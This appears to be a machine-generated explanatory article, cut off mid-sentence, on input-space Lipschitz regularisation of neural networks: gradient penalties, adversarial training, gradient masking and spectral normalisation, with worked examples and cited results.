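# Input-space Lipschitz regularisation of neural networks, and how it differs from penalising weight gradients

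## What is a Lipschitz constant, and why does it matter for small input changes?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 2, two outputs are at most twice as far apart as their inputs, and if it is 1, they are no farther apart than their inputs. The German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz wrote down an early form of this bound in 1864, in a study of Fourier series. He used it again about a decade later to show when a differential equation has only one solution, according to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). Machine learning researchers took it up in the 2010s after finding that accurate neural networks can change their answer when an input changes imperceptibly.

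Input-space Lipschitz regularisation means training or building a network so that its Lipschitz constant stays small. Penalties on the weight gradient have similar formulas because they also shrink a derivative, but they limit how the training loss responds to changes in the network's parameters, which is a different property with different uses.

### One function, two derivatives

A neural network is a function f(x; θ). The input x is a list of numbers; for an image, these are the brightness values of every pixel in every colour. Training adjusts the parameters θ, also called weights, which can number in the billions. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. A plain network alternates two kinds of step. The first multiplies the incoming numbers by a weight matrix and adds a constant vector. The second applies a simple nonlinear function to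 each number separately, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss and written here as loss(x, y; θ). It is a single number that is small when the correct class y gets a high score relative to the other classes, and large otherwise.

The loss has one gradient with respect to the weights θ and another with respect to the input x. The weight gradient, computed with x fixed, measures how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. Ordinary training repeatedly computes this gradient on some examples and moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction. The input gradient, computed with θ fixed, measures how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output backwards, computes both.

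### Small changes, wrong answers

Ordinary training does not use the input gradient, but someone trying to fool the network can. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a different class of their choosing. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They called the altered images adversarial examples, meaning inputs changed slightly and deliberately to make the model err. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every altered image an ostrich.

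Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0% on the networks they were aimed at. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read but still left 51% of the answers correct. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Many of the adversarial images also fooled other networks, including some that Szegedy and colleagues had trained on separate data.

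Whether a change to x is small depends on how we measure it, and two measures are most common. Here δ is the list of changes to the individual numbers in x.

- The ℓ2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length: square the entries of δ, add them up, take the square root.
- The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single number. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 may alter every pixel, but none by more than 0.01.

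A robustness figure means little without its norm, because the ℓ2 size of an input change can be up to √d times its ℓ∞ size, where d is the number of values in the input. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has d = 150,528, so changing every value by 0.007, too little to see at any one pixel, gives a change with an ℓ2 size of about 2.7.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the same arithmetic to explain why such tiny changes succeed. If a score is a weighted sum, w·x, then raising each input by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative increases the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε however many inputs there are, but its effect grows in proportion to their number. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same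 method to work on them. Their fast gradient sign method takes the sign of each entry in the input gradient of the loss, multiplies it by ε and adds the result to the image. With ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, the method changed GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph.

Neural networks can be vulnerable to small input changes even before training. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that convolutional networks with random weights usually have adversarial examples at an ℓ2 distance of order ‖x‖/√d from the input x, where d is the input dimension, and that a single gradient step finds them. The proof assumes a fixed depth, a smooth activation function and layers that do not widen too much. Newer systems are vulnerable too. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision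 language models* (2026) describes an attack on the image-reading component of a vision language model that makes the model mistake a military tank for an ambulance.

### The constant itself

Fix the weights and regard f as a function of x alone. Its global Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. The bars stand for length, in ℓ2 unless stated otherwise. The function f here means the scores and not the final label. A label jumps from one class to another at a decision boundary, so no finite L could work for it.

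A local Lipschitz constant satisfies the same inequality, but only for pairs of inputs inside some region, such as a small ball around one photograph. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, define it over any open set of inputs. The local constant can be much smaller than the global one. For example, the function max(0, 3x) has a global constant of 3, but its local constant near x = −5 is 0 because the function is flat there. Similarly, a network's output may change slowly around every real photograph, while its global constant is large because of one steep region far from any photograph.

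Let f(x) = w·x be a linear score with w = (3, 4), so that f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. If x changes by δ, the score changes by w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this change is at most the length of w times the length of δ. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so an input change of length 0.1 moves the score by at most 0.5. The change δ = (0.06, 0.08) points in the same direction as w and reaches this limit, since 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5. The change (0.08, −0.06) has the same length but leaves the score the same. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 5, which describes only the worst direction. If input changes are measured in ℓ∞ instead, the constant is 3 + 4 = 7, and raising both inputs by 0.1 raises the score by 0.7.

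A real network has many outputs and bends as x moves. The Jacobian J(x) takes over the role of w. It is the matrix of derivatives of all the outputs with respect to all the inputs, one row per output, and for a tiny change δ the outputs move by approximately J(x)δ. The spectral norm of a matrix, ‖J‖, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector; it equals the matrix's largest singular value. For a differentiable network,

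L = the largest value of ‖J(x)‖ over all inputs x

For a differentiable network, the Lipschitz constant L equals the largest spectral norm ‖J‖ of the Jacobian J over all inputs (strictly the supremum, since the network may only approach it). Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, state this as the basis for estimating the constant. A straight path from x to x′ can be split into tiny steps, each of which moves the output by at most ‖J‖ times the length of the step. The whole path therefore moves the output by at most the largest ‖J‖ along it times ‖x − x′‖, so L is no greater than the largest spectral norm. L is no smaller either, because at a point where ‖J‖ is at or near its largest value, a tiny step in the direction that J stretches most moves the output by almost exactly ‖J‖ times the length of the step. When the network outputs a single score, the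 Jacobian is one row and its spectral norm is the length of the gradient, and the linear example gives 5 again.

The first half of the argument needs every point on the line between two inputs to be a legitimate input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives this as a condition for the equality between the Lipschitz constant and the largest Jacobian norm, and images with pixel values between 0 and 1 satisfy it. ReLU networks also need special treatment because the ReLU has a corner at zero and no derivative there. Jordan and Dimakis showed that the equality still holds if one replaces the missing derivative at each corner with the Jacobians of nearby smooth points and their averages. They also found that software can return the wrong slope. The function 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x) is simply x, with slope 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns a slope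 of 2 at zero because it counts the slope of the ReLU there as 0. Jordan and Dimakis proved that such cases occur only for a vanishingly small set of weight settings.

### What happens across many layers

Finding the largest spectral norm over all inputs is hard. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two layers, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A cheap upper bound exists all the same. If one function magnifies distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, then the two in sequence magnify them by at most L₁ · L₂. For a network of K layers,

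L ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K.

The factors in the composition rule are easy to get. A layer that multiplies by a matrix W and adds a constant has a Lipschitz constant equal to the spectral norm of W, because the added constant cancels in the difference between two outputs. The ReLU contributes a factor of 1, since replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image, also contributes a factor of 1.

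Szegedy and colleagues calculated these factors for AlexNet in the same paper that introduced adversarial examples. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers that follow. All eight are above 1, so the bounds allow a disturbance to grow at every one of these layers, starting with the first. Their product, which the paper does not calculate, is about 793,000, and AlexNet's contrast-normalisation layers, which rescale activity within the network, would add further factors. The composition rule therefore does not rule out an image change of length 0.01 moving the scores by nearly 8,000.

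The bounds offer a possible explanation for the adversarial examples in Szegedy and colleagues' paper, in which a small disturbance may grow from layer to layer until it overwhelms the correct answer. They do not prove that this happens, because the product of the layer bounds is often far above the network's true Lipschitz constant. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small bounds rule out adversarial examples but large bounds do not imply them. They suggested adding a penalty on each layer's bound during training. Spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm, acts on the same quantity.

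### Defending a network and counting the result

Most defences leave the Lipschitz constant alone. *Does Order Matter* (2026) names adversarial training as the most widely used: training on inputs that an attack has first altered to raise the loss as much as it can. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form,

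minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Each round of training uses both the input gradient and the weight gradient. The attack increases the loss by changing the image in several small steps along the sign of the input gradient, bringing the image back within the allowed distance after each one. Training then updates the weights θ using the weight gradient at the altered image. Against the strongest attacks in the test suite, the resulting network kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

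The method works because it searches for a bad direction. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained an MNIST network on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, and its error rate on adversarial images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size instead, the error was 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. But the attack used in training finds only some bad inputs and may miss the worst. Brau and colleagues point out that the procedure minimises an underestimate of the true worst-case loss, so it comes with no guarantee.

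There are two ways to report how robust a network is. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a chosen set of attacks, often a standard collection such as AutoAttack. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which there is also a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the answer. Certified accuracy requires a correct classification because such a proof can also exist for an input that the network misclassifies.

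Suppose attacks of a given size fail on 60 of 100 test images and a proof of robustness succeeds for 45. The number of images on which the network is truly robust is between 45 and 60, because an attack can fail where another would succeed, and a proof can fail even when no attack exists. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) writes this ordering as certified ≤ true ≤ empirical. A better attack can reduce the upper figure but not the lower one, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gives this as the reason to want certificates in settings such as driving and medical imaging.

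A small, known Lipschitz constant is one route to such proofs, which raises the question of how to limit a network's sensitivity to its inputs without losing too much accuracy. Limiting its sensitivity to its weights is a different problem, as the linear score f(x) = w·x illustrates. The derivative with respect to the input is w, and the derivative with respect to the weights is x. At the input x = (0.1, 0.2), the first has length 5 and the second about 0.22. Flatness, the property that small changes to the weights barely change the loss, concerns the second kind of derivative, and a small value for that derivative does not make the first one small.

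## What does penalising the input gradient do?

The most direct way to limit a network's sensitivity to its inputs is to measure that sensitivity at every training example and add it to the quantity that training minimises. The objective becomes the average over the training examples of

loss(x, y; θ) + λ · ‖∇ₓ loss(x, y; θ)‖.

Here ∇ₓ loss is the input gradient, and λ is a positive number, fixed before training, that sets how much accuracy to trade for a smaller gradient. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training.

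### From the worst nearby loss to a penalty

Suppose an attacker may add to x any change δ whose ℓp size is at most ε, and write g for the input gradient at x. For a small δ the loss is close to linear, so

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ.

The attacker's problem is to make g·δ as large as the budget allows. This is the linear score w·x again, with g in place of w, so the loss rises by ε times the ordinary length of g under an ℓ2 budget, and by ε times the sum of its absolute values, the ℓ1 norm, under an ℓ∞ budget. Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, covers the remaining cases:

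worst loss within the ball ≈ loss(x) + ε · ‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The number q is the dual exponent of p. To defend against ℓ∞ attacks one should therefore penalise the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, used this formula to connect the penalty with adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on the average of the loss on a clean image and the loss on a copy altered by a one-step attack. Substituting the approximation into that average gives loss(x) + (ε/2)·‖g‖_q, so for small ε, one-step adversarial training is the same as training with a gradient penalty with λ = ε/2.

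Some researchers penalise the square of the norm, which corresponds to a slightly different attacker. If δ has no hard limit but ‖δ‖²/(2ε) is subtracted from the attacker's gain, the attacker does best by moving a distance ε‖g‖, for a net gain of (ε/2)·‖g‖². The squared penalty puts more weight on examples where the gradient is already large.

The equivalence rests on an approximation, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested it. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 using ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient penalties, the matching one-step attacks, and seven-step adversarial training, each at many strengths. After they rescaled ε to account for the choice of norm, the curves for the penalties and the one-step attacks nearly coincided. Whichever training method they used, a network's average gradient norm nearly determined its vulnerability. However, the attacks in this experiment changed each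 pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of what the usual CIFAR-10 benchmark allows, and a linear approximation is much more accurate for such small changes.

The same work gives a reason to expect large input gradients without a penalty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that in standard feedforward networks with freshly initialised weights, the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient grows with the square root of the input dimension. When they enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels, this growth persisted after ordinary training but disappeared with strong regularisation.

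### Training on a derivative

The penalty contains the gradient with respect to the input, so gradient descent has to differentiate that gradient with respect to the weights. In the early 1990s, Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun developed a three-step procedure for doing this, called double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on new data.

1. Run the network forward and then backward to the input, which gives g, and keep a record of every operation in both passes.
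2. Compute the norm of g and add λ times it to the loss.
3. Run backward through the whole record, including the first backward pass, to obtain the derivative of the sum with respect to the weights.

The last step computes how g would change if each weight moved. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) revived the method as a defence in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, testing it on three datasets of digits and letters. Each batch took slightly more than twice as long as in ordinary training, while one-step adversarial training took about three times as long. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports a larger slowdown, a factor of about four, for an explicit penalty on input derivatives.

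Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalised networks resisted attack images made for other networks well. Attack images made for the penalised networks fooled all the networks, but they also looked different from the other attack images. In a pilot with 11 people, participants chose the attacker's target digit as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the altered MNIST images made for the penalised network, compared with 2.0% for an undefended network. The attacker apparently had to alter the digit itself, though the sample is too small to be strong evidence.

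Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, removed the second-order step. The length of the input gradient is the slope of the loss in its steepest direction, and their algorithm estimates that slope for each training image from two evaluations of the loss.

1. Compute g with one ordinary backward pass.
2. Divide g by its length to get a direction d, and from here on treat d as a constant.
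3. Move the image a short distance h = 0.01 along d, to z = x + h·d.
4. Estimate the squared gradient norm as ((loss(z) − loss(x)) / h)².
5. Add λ times this estimate to the loss and update the weights with an ordinary backward pass.

For an ℓ∞ defence, d is sign(g) divided by the square root of the number of inputs, which makes the estimate proportional to the squared ℓ1 norm of g. On networks of CIFAR-10 size, the method ran about 50% faster than double backpropagation. Training a ResNet-50 on 1,000-class ImageNet took about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours without a defence.

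Finlay and Oberman called their results competitive with adversarial training, which is fair for small attacks but generous for larger ones. On CIFAR-10, their best ℓ1-penalised network misclassified 18.5% of images under attacks of size 2/255 (two steps on the 256-level pixel scale), compared with 16.8% for seven-step adversarial training at that size. At 8/255 the figures were 58.7% and 46.0%. The penalised network did better on clean images, with 9.0% errors against 16.3% for the network adversarially trained at 8/255, and took less than half as long to train. On ImageNet, attacks of size 8/255 pushed the correct class out of the network's top five guesses on 95.9% of images, though the penalty there used the ℓ2 norm, which does not match an ℓ∞ attack.

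### Loss, Jacobian and critic

Three similarly named penalties limit different things. The objective above penalises the gradient of the loss, which by the chain rule is a weighted sum of the rows of the Jacobian, one row per class. With the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class), the weight on each row is the predicted probability of that class, with 1 subtracted for the correct class. If a network gives the correct class 0.90 and two others 0.08 and 0.02, the weights are −0.10, 0.08 and 0.02. The penalty therefore hardly restrains the third class's score, even if a small change to the image would raise it sharply.

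A Jacobian penalty limits how sensitive every output score is to the input. *Teaching the Teacher* (2025), which is about turning networks into short formulas, writes it as the task loss plus λ times the average of ‖J(x)‖²_F. The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is never smaller than the spectral norm, so a small value caps how far any tiny change at x can move the outputs. Computing the exact Jacobian ordinarily takes one backward pass per output, which would mean 1,000 for ImageNet. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) derives a two-part penalty for a classifier that works on a learned internal code. The cross-entropy term penalises the part of the Jacobian along which the loss curves most, and a second term, which encourages consistent outputs, penalises all output dimensions equally.

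The third penalty comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make images and a second network, the discriminator or critic, learns to tell them from real ones. In the Wasserstein version the critic's job is to estimate a distance between the real and the generated images. That distance is the largest gap in average score that any function with Lipschitz constant at most 1 can open between the two sets. Without the limit, a critic could widen the gap for ever by multiplying its scores. Ishaan Gulrajani and colleagues therefore added a term in 2017 that pushes the length of the critic's input gradient towards 1. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, write the general form as

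λ · average of ( ‖∇ₓ f(x)‖² − K² )²,

where f is the critic's score. A positive K encourages a Lipschitz constant of about K, and K = 0 simply discourages steep changes. For the Wasserstein critic the average runs over random points on straight lines between real and generated images, because there the critic's slope has to carry information to the generator. A classifier's penalty pushes towards zero; this one also penalises a critic that is too flat.

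The use of loss-based penalties extends beyond image classifiers. *RobustVLA* (2025) applies one to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions, penalising the squared gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action with respect to the observation. It caps each penalty to stop it from growing too large, but a capped penalty is constant, so it provides no gradient to the weights at the steepest inputs.

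### ImageNet, and why the ReLU got in the way

Until 2024 the general verdict was that gradient penalties worked on small images and fell well behind adversarial training on large ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, overturned much of it. They took a Swin Transformer, a vision model that processes an image in patches, started from a pre-trained copy and trained it for 100 epochs (passes through the ImageNet training set) on

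0.8 · loss + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓ loss‖₁, with ε = 4/255.

The training code divides pixel values by σ = 0.225, so ε/σ is the attack size in the units of the network's input. The second term is therefore 1.2 times the first-order estimate of how much an ℓ∞ attack of this size raises the loss. Training used only unaltered images.

A network trained with an input-gradient penalty kept 51.58% accuracy against AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.12% for three-step adversarial training with the same recipe and 0% for ordinary training. The penalty therefore achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, and it took about 60% of the time per batch (1.85 seconds against 2.94, with ordinary training at 0.75). Accuracy on clean images was 77.78% with the penalty, 77.20% with adversarial training and 84.19% with ordinary training. A heavier penalty weight raised robust accuracy to 52.48%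 but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts had done so much worse with nearly the same formula because their networks used ReLUs. To test this, they took a pre-trained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU functions, which have a similar shape but no corner at zero, and briefly retrained each version. They then trained every version for 50 epochs with each defence. Robust accuracy is again measured under AutoAttack at 4/255.

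| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing the ReLU with the GELU added about 23 points to the robust accuracy of networks trained with the gradient penalty, but only one point to that of adversarially trained networks. The penalty depends on the network's slopes, which in a ReLU network jump whenever a unit switches on or off. The derivative used in training omits those jumps, so a weight update that seems to reduce the penalty may not do so. Adversarial training only needs the loss itself to be well behaved. The transformer in the main experiment already uses smooth activations, which is probably why the penalty, a method from the 1990s,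 started to work on ImageNet with little modification.

The optimiser also mattered, because the size of the gradient changes drastically at the start of training. A non-adaptive optimiser or too high an initial learning rate made performance crash even on smooth networks. Finlay and Oberman, however, had obtained decent CIFAR-10 results with ordinary ReLUs. Their finite step h may explain this, since the change in loss over a short distance includes the effect of any corners in between.

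### Only near the data, only to first order

The first of two objections to every penalty of this kind is that it constrains the gradient only at the training examples, while a Lipschitz constant is a maximum over all inputs. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) warns that the largest gradient found on the training data can grossly underestimate the constant. The penalty can fail to control the gradient even on unseen images of the same kind. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, the average gradient norm fell on the training images during training but rose on the test images.

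Rosca and colleagues reply that limiting the gradient everywhere can be worse than limiting it only near the data. Natural images fill a tiny part of the input space, and a network forced to be smooth across all of it uses capacity on regions that contain no photographs. They tested this on a toy task, separating two interlocking crescents of points. A network held to a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 everywhere by spectral normalisation fitted the crescents badly, while one with a gradient penalty fitted them well. Allowing a constant of 10, or rescaling the data, largely fixed the first network's poor fit, so the experiment is as much evidence about choosing the constant as about where to impose it. For ordinary test photographs, the ImageNet result is a better answer, because its 51.58% was measured on images the network had never seen.

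The second objection is that the gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of x. Finlay and Oberman made this precise. Let ℓ(x) be the highest wrong score minus the correct score, which is negative as long as the answer is right. Let ω(ε) be the largest error that the linear approximation of ℓ makes over a distance ε. No change smaller than ε can then cause a mistake if

(−ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ₓ ℓ(x)‖ ≥ ε,

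with the dual norm in the denominator. Robustness thus needs a comfortable lead for the correct class, a small gradient and little curvature, and the penalty acts directly on the gradient alone. Their finite-difference version also presses on curvature indirectly, because any bend in the loss between x and z enters the estimate. The quantity ω(ε) is hard to compute for a real network, so they could only estimate it, and the inequality gives a rough gauge and no guarantee.

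The ImageNet experiments are consistent with this account. At attack sizes of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, the penalised network trailed the adversarially trained one by 0.42, 1.18 and 4.54 points. The first two gaps may understate the penalised network's disadvantage, because the other network was trained only against attacks of 4/255. The two networks had almost identical gradient norms and curvature at the clean images, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that both quantities rose faster in the penalised network along the path from each image to its attacked version.

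One-step adversarial training does not do as well as the gradient penalty at these sizes, despite the equivalence. In the same study, the one-step version collapsed during training, even with a random starting point. At epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy against the one-step attack but under 10% against a 100-step attack. The gradient penalty showed no such collapse. Adding the penalty at attacked images for one epoch to an adversarially trained network gave 56.49%, slightly above adversarial training alone. Penalising the gradient only at clean images therefore seems to account for much of the remaining gap, but applying the penalty at attacked images brings back the computation needed to find them.

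### Penalties inside the network and on the gradient's direction

Several works from 2025 and 2026 penalise the individual layers rather than the whole network. The average input gradient over the data can be small while a few inputs keep very steep gradients, and those are the inputs an attacker will look for. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) compares an ordinary input-gradient penalty with one on the derivatives of each layer. It reports that the 99th percentile of input-gradient size was nearly four times as high under the ordinary penalty.

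Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, proposes a layer-wise penalty that fits in a few lines of code. It multiplies the squared slope of each unit's activation function by the squared length of the unit's row of weights, sums over the units in each layer and averages over the layers. Each layer's sum is the squared Frobenius norm of that layer's Jacobian. The penalty can be computed from one forward pass, without double backpropagation. Across 960 training runs on small fully connected networks, average accuracy was 76.70% with this penalty, 76.36% with an input-gradient penalty and 76.27% with no regulariser. The gain over the input-gradient penalty is statistically significant but tiny in practice. Martnishn tested noisy inputs and wrong labels but no adversarial attacks, so there is still little evidence that layer-wise penalties work as a defence.

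Another line of work constrains the gradient's direction. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that input gradients concentrated on the edges of objects in their robust networks but looked like noise in ordinary ones. When they trained a network to align its class-score gradients with the edges in the image, without penalising gradient size, it reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack. *DeepDefense* (2025) encourages the gradient at each layer to be parallel to that layer's input. When it is, changes at right angles to the input leave the loss unchanged to first order. The method does not protect against changes along the input, which make an image brighter or dimmer overall.

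Johnson and Rim (2026) avoid input derivatives in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each region of inputs that activate the same units, so the weights and the pattern of active units give the directions in which the network is most sensitive. Removing those directions from attack perturbations cut the attacks' success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions only cut it to 25.42%. Training against the sensitive directions takes about as much computation as 2.8 attack steps. It matched 40-step adversarial training for perturbations of up to 1.2% of the image's ℓ2 norm and fell behind for larger ones. These results are all on MNIST, and it is unknown whether they carry over to larger images.

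### Small gradients that hide a weakness

The most serious worry about small input gradients is that they can appear without any gain in robustness. For example, suppose a two-class network's scores differ by 2 at some image, and this difference is linear in the input, with a gradient of ℓ2 length 5. The decision boundary is then 2/5 = 0.4 away, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss has length 5/(1 + e²), or about 0.6. Multiplying both scores by 10 raises the difference to 20 and its slope to 50, so the boundary is still 0.4 away and the network classifies every input as before. But the loss gradient now has length 50/(1 + e²⁰), or about 0.0000001. Multiplying by 60 instead makes the gradient so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero.

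Where the gradient of the loss is zero, an attack that follows it leaves the image unchanged, and the evaluation records a success for the defence. Researchers call this gradient masking, or gradient obfuscation. Ross and Doshi-Velez found it in defensive distillation, an earlier defence that retrains a network on its own softened predictions. On two of their three datasets, the one-step attack usually returned the original image because the gradient had rounded to zero. Attack images made using another network easily fooled the distilled one. Gradient masking can also arise by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on voting ballots, two network designs made such confident predictions that the gradients vanished during the attack, and changing the attack's loss function overcame the problem.

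Saturation is only one of the causes. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists three that Anish Athalye and colleagues identified in 2018: shattered gradients, which non-differentiable steps make wrong or undefined; stochastic gradients, which change from run to run because the defence is random; and gradients that vanish or explode. They broke a series of published defences by finding a way round each problem. According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), this discredited many reported figures and led the field to adopt AutoAttack as its standard test.

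Does the gradient penalty itself cause masking? It could in principle, since its aim is a small loss gradient and a saturated loss has one. Finlay and Oberman's inequality shows what to look for, because rescaling the scores changes the lead of the correct class and the gradient of ℓ by the same factor and so gains nothing. The empirical test is to attack the network in ways that masking cannot block:

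- Attacks with a different loss, for example one based on the differences between scores, which does not flatten when the network is confident.
- Attacks that use no gradients. The Square attack, one of AutoAttack's four parts, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps whichever ones raise the loss. The Boundary attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and walks it towards the original.
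- Transferred attacks, made on another network whose gradients are usable.
- Larger budgets and more steps. Accuracy should fall to zero as ε grows, because a large enough change can turn any image into another.

Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 images per dataset with four methods, including the Boundary attack, and kept the smallest successful change for each image. The ordinary gradient-based attack found it for most images, but another method did for a significant share, so using a single attack would have overstated robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran more checks on their ImageNet network. Its accuracy was 63.59% on attack images transferred from the adversarially trained network and 54% under a direct 100-step gradient attack. The direct attack is expected to be stronger when gradients are informative. Doubling AutoAttack's iterations broke only a further 0.02% of images,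 and adding two more attacks broke 0.08%. Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as ε grew. These results make gradient masking an unlikely explanation for the 51.58%. Such checks are still routine. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that its defence's accuracy approaches zero at large budgets and that attacks with access to the gradients do more damage than those without.

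In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct guesses. On a small CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy under a standard gradient attack from 5% to 56%. The input gradients had become smaller and pointed in unstable directions. But the network failed the transfer test, because attack images made on an ordinarily trained network still fooled it. The vulnerable regions therefore remained, and gradient attacks had only become worse at finding them. Adding adversarial training also helped against transferred attacks. Under a strong gradient attack, the combination reached 36.27% accuracy, compared with 24.87% for ordinary adversarial training.

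Surviving all these attacks does not prove that a network is robust. A proof requires a bound on how fast the scores can change anywhere near an image, and a penalty averaged over training points does not provide one.

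## How do spectral normalisation and orthogonal layers limit sensitivity?

Spectral normalisation and orthogonal layers constrain a network's weight matrices to limit how far the output can move when the input moves. This is different from making the loss insensitive to the weights. For example, dividing the weights of the earlier linear score, w = (3, 4), by their length cuts its Lipschitz constant from 5 to 1 but doesn't change its derivative with respect to the weights. Yoshida and Miyato (2017) drew the same distinction in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*. Earlier work had linked good performance on new data to flatness, and they proposed looking at sensitivity to the input instead.

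Unlike the effect of a gradient penalty, the limit on sensitivity also holds at every input, because the spectral norm of a weight matrix is computed from the weights alone.

### Power iteration

Computing every singular value of every weight matrix at each training step would be slow, so most methods estimate only the largest one, the spectral norm, by power iteration. Power iteration starts with any vector of length 1 and multiplies it by W. The length of the result is a first estimate of the spectral norm. The method then rescales the result to length 1 and multiplies it by Wᵀ, and the new length is a better estimate. Further rounds improve the estimate because each multiplication stretches the vector most along the direction that W amplifies most, so the vector gradually turns that way.

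Let W have the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), and start from v = (1, 0).

1. Multiplying by W gives (3, 4), with length 5. Rescaled, this is (0.6, 0.8).
2. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives (5, 4), with length 6.40. Rescaled, this is (0.78, 0.62).
3. Multiplying by W gives (2.34, 6.25), with length 6.67. Rescaled, this is (0.35, 0.94).
4. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives (4.80, 4.68), with length 6.70.

The true spectral norm of W is √45, or about 6.708, because the singular values of W are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are 45 and 5. W cannot stretch a unit vector beyond this length, so an unfinished run always underestimates the norm, as Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) point out in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*. An underestimate can invalidate a proof that depends on the norm.

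The speed of power iteration depends on the ratio between the two largest singular values. Here they are 6.708 and 2.236, a ratio of 3, and near the end each multiplication cuts the error about ninefold. If the two are almost equal, convergence is very slow. Because the weights barely change from one training step to the next, Yoshida and Miyato started each step with the vector from the previous one, and found that a single round per step was enough.

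### Penalty, normalisation and projection

Yoshida and Miyato used the estimate in a penalty. They minimised

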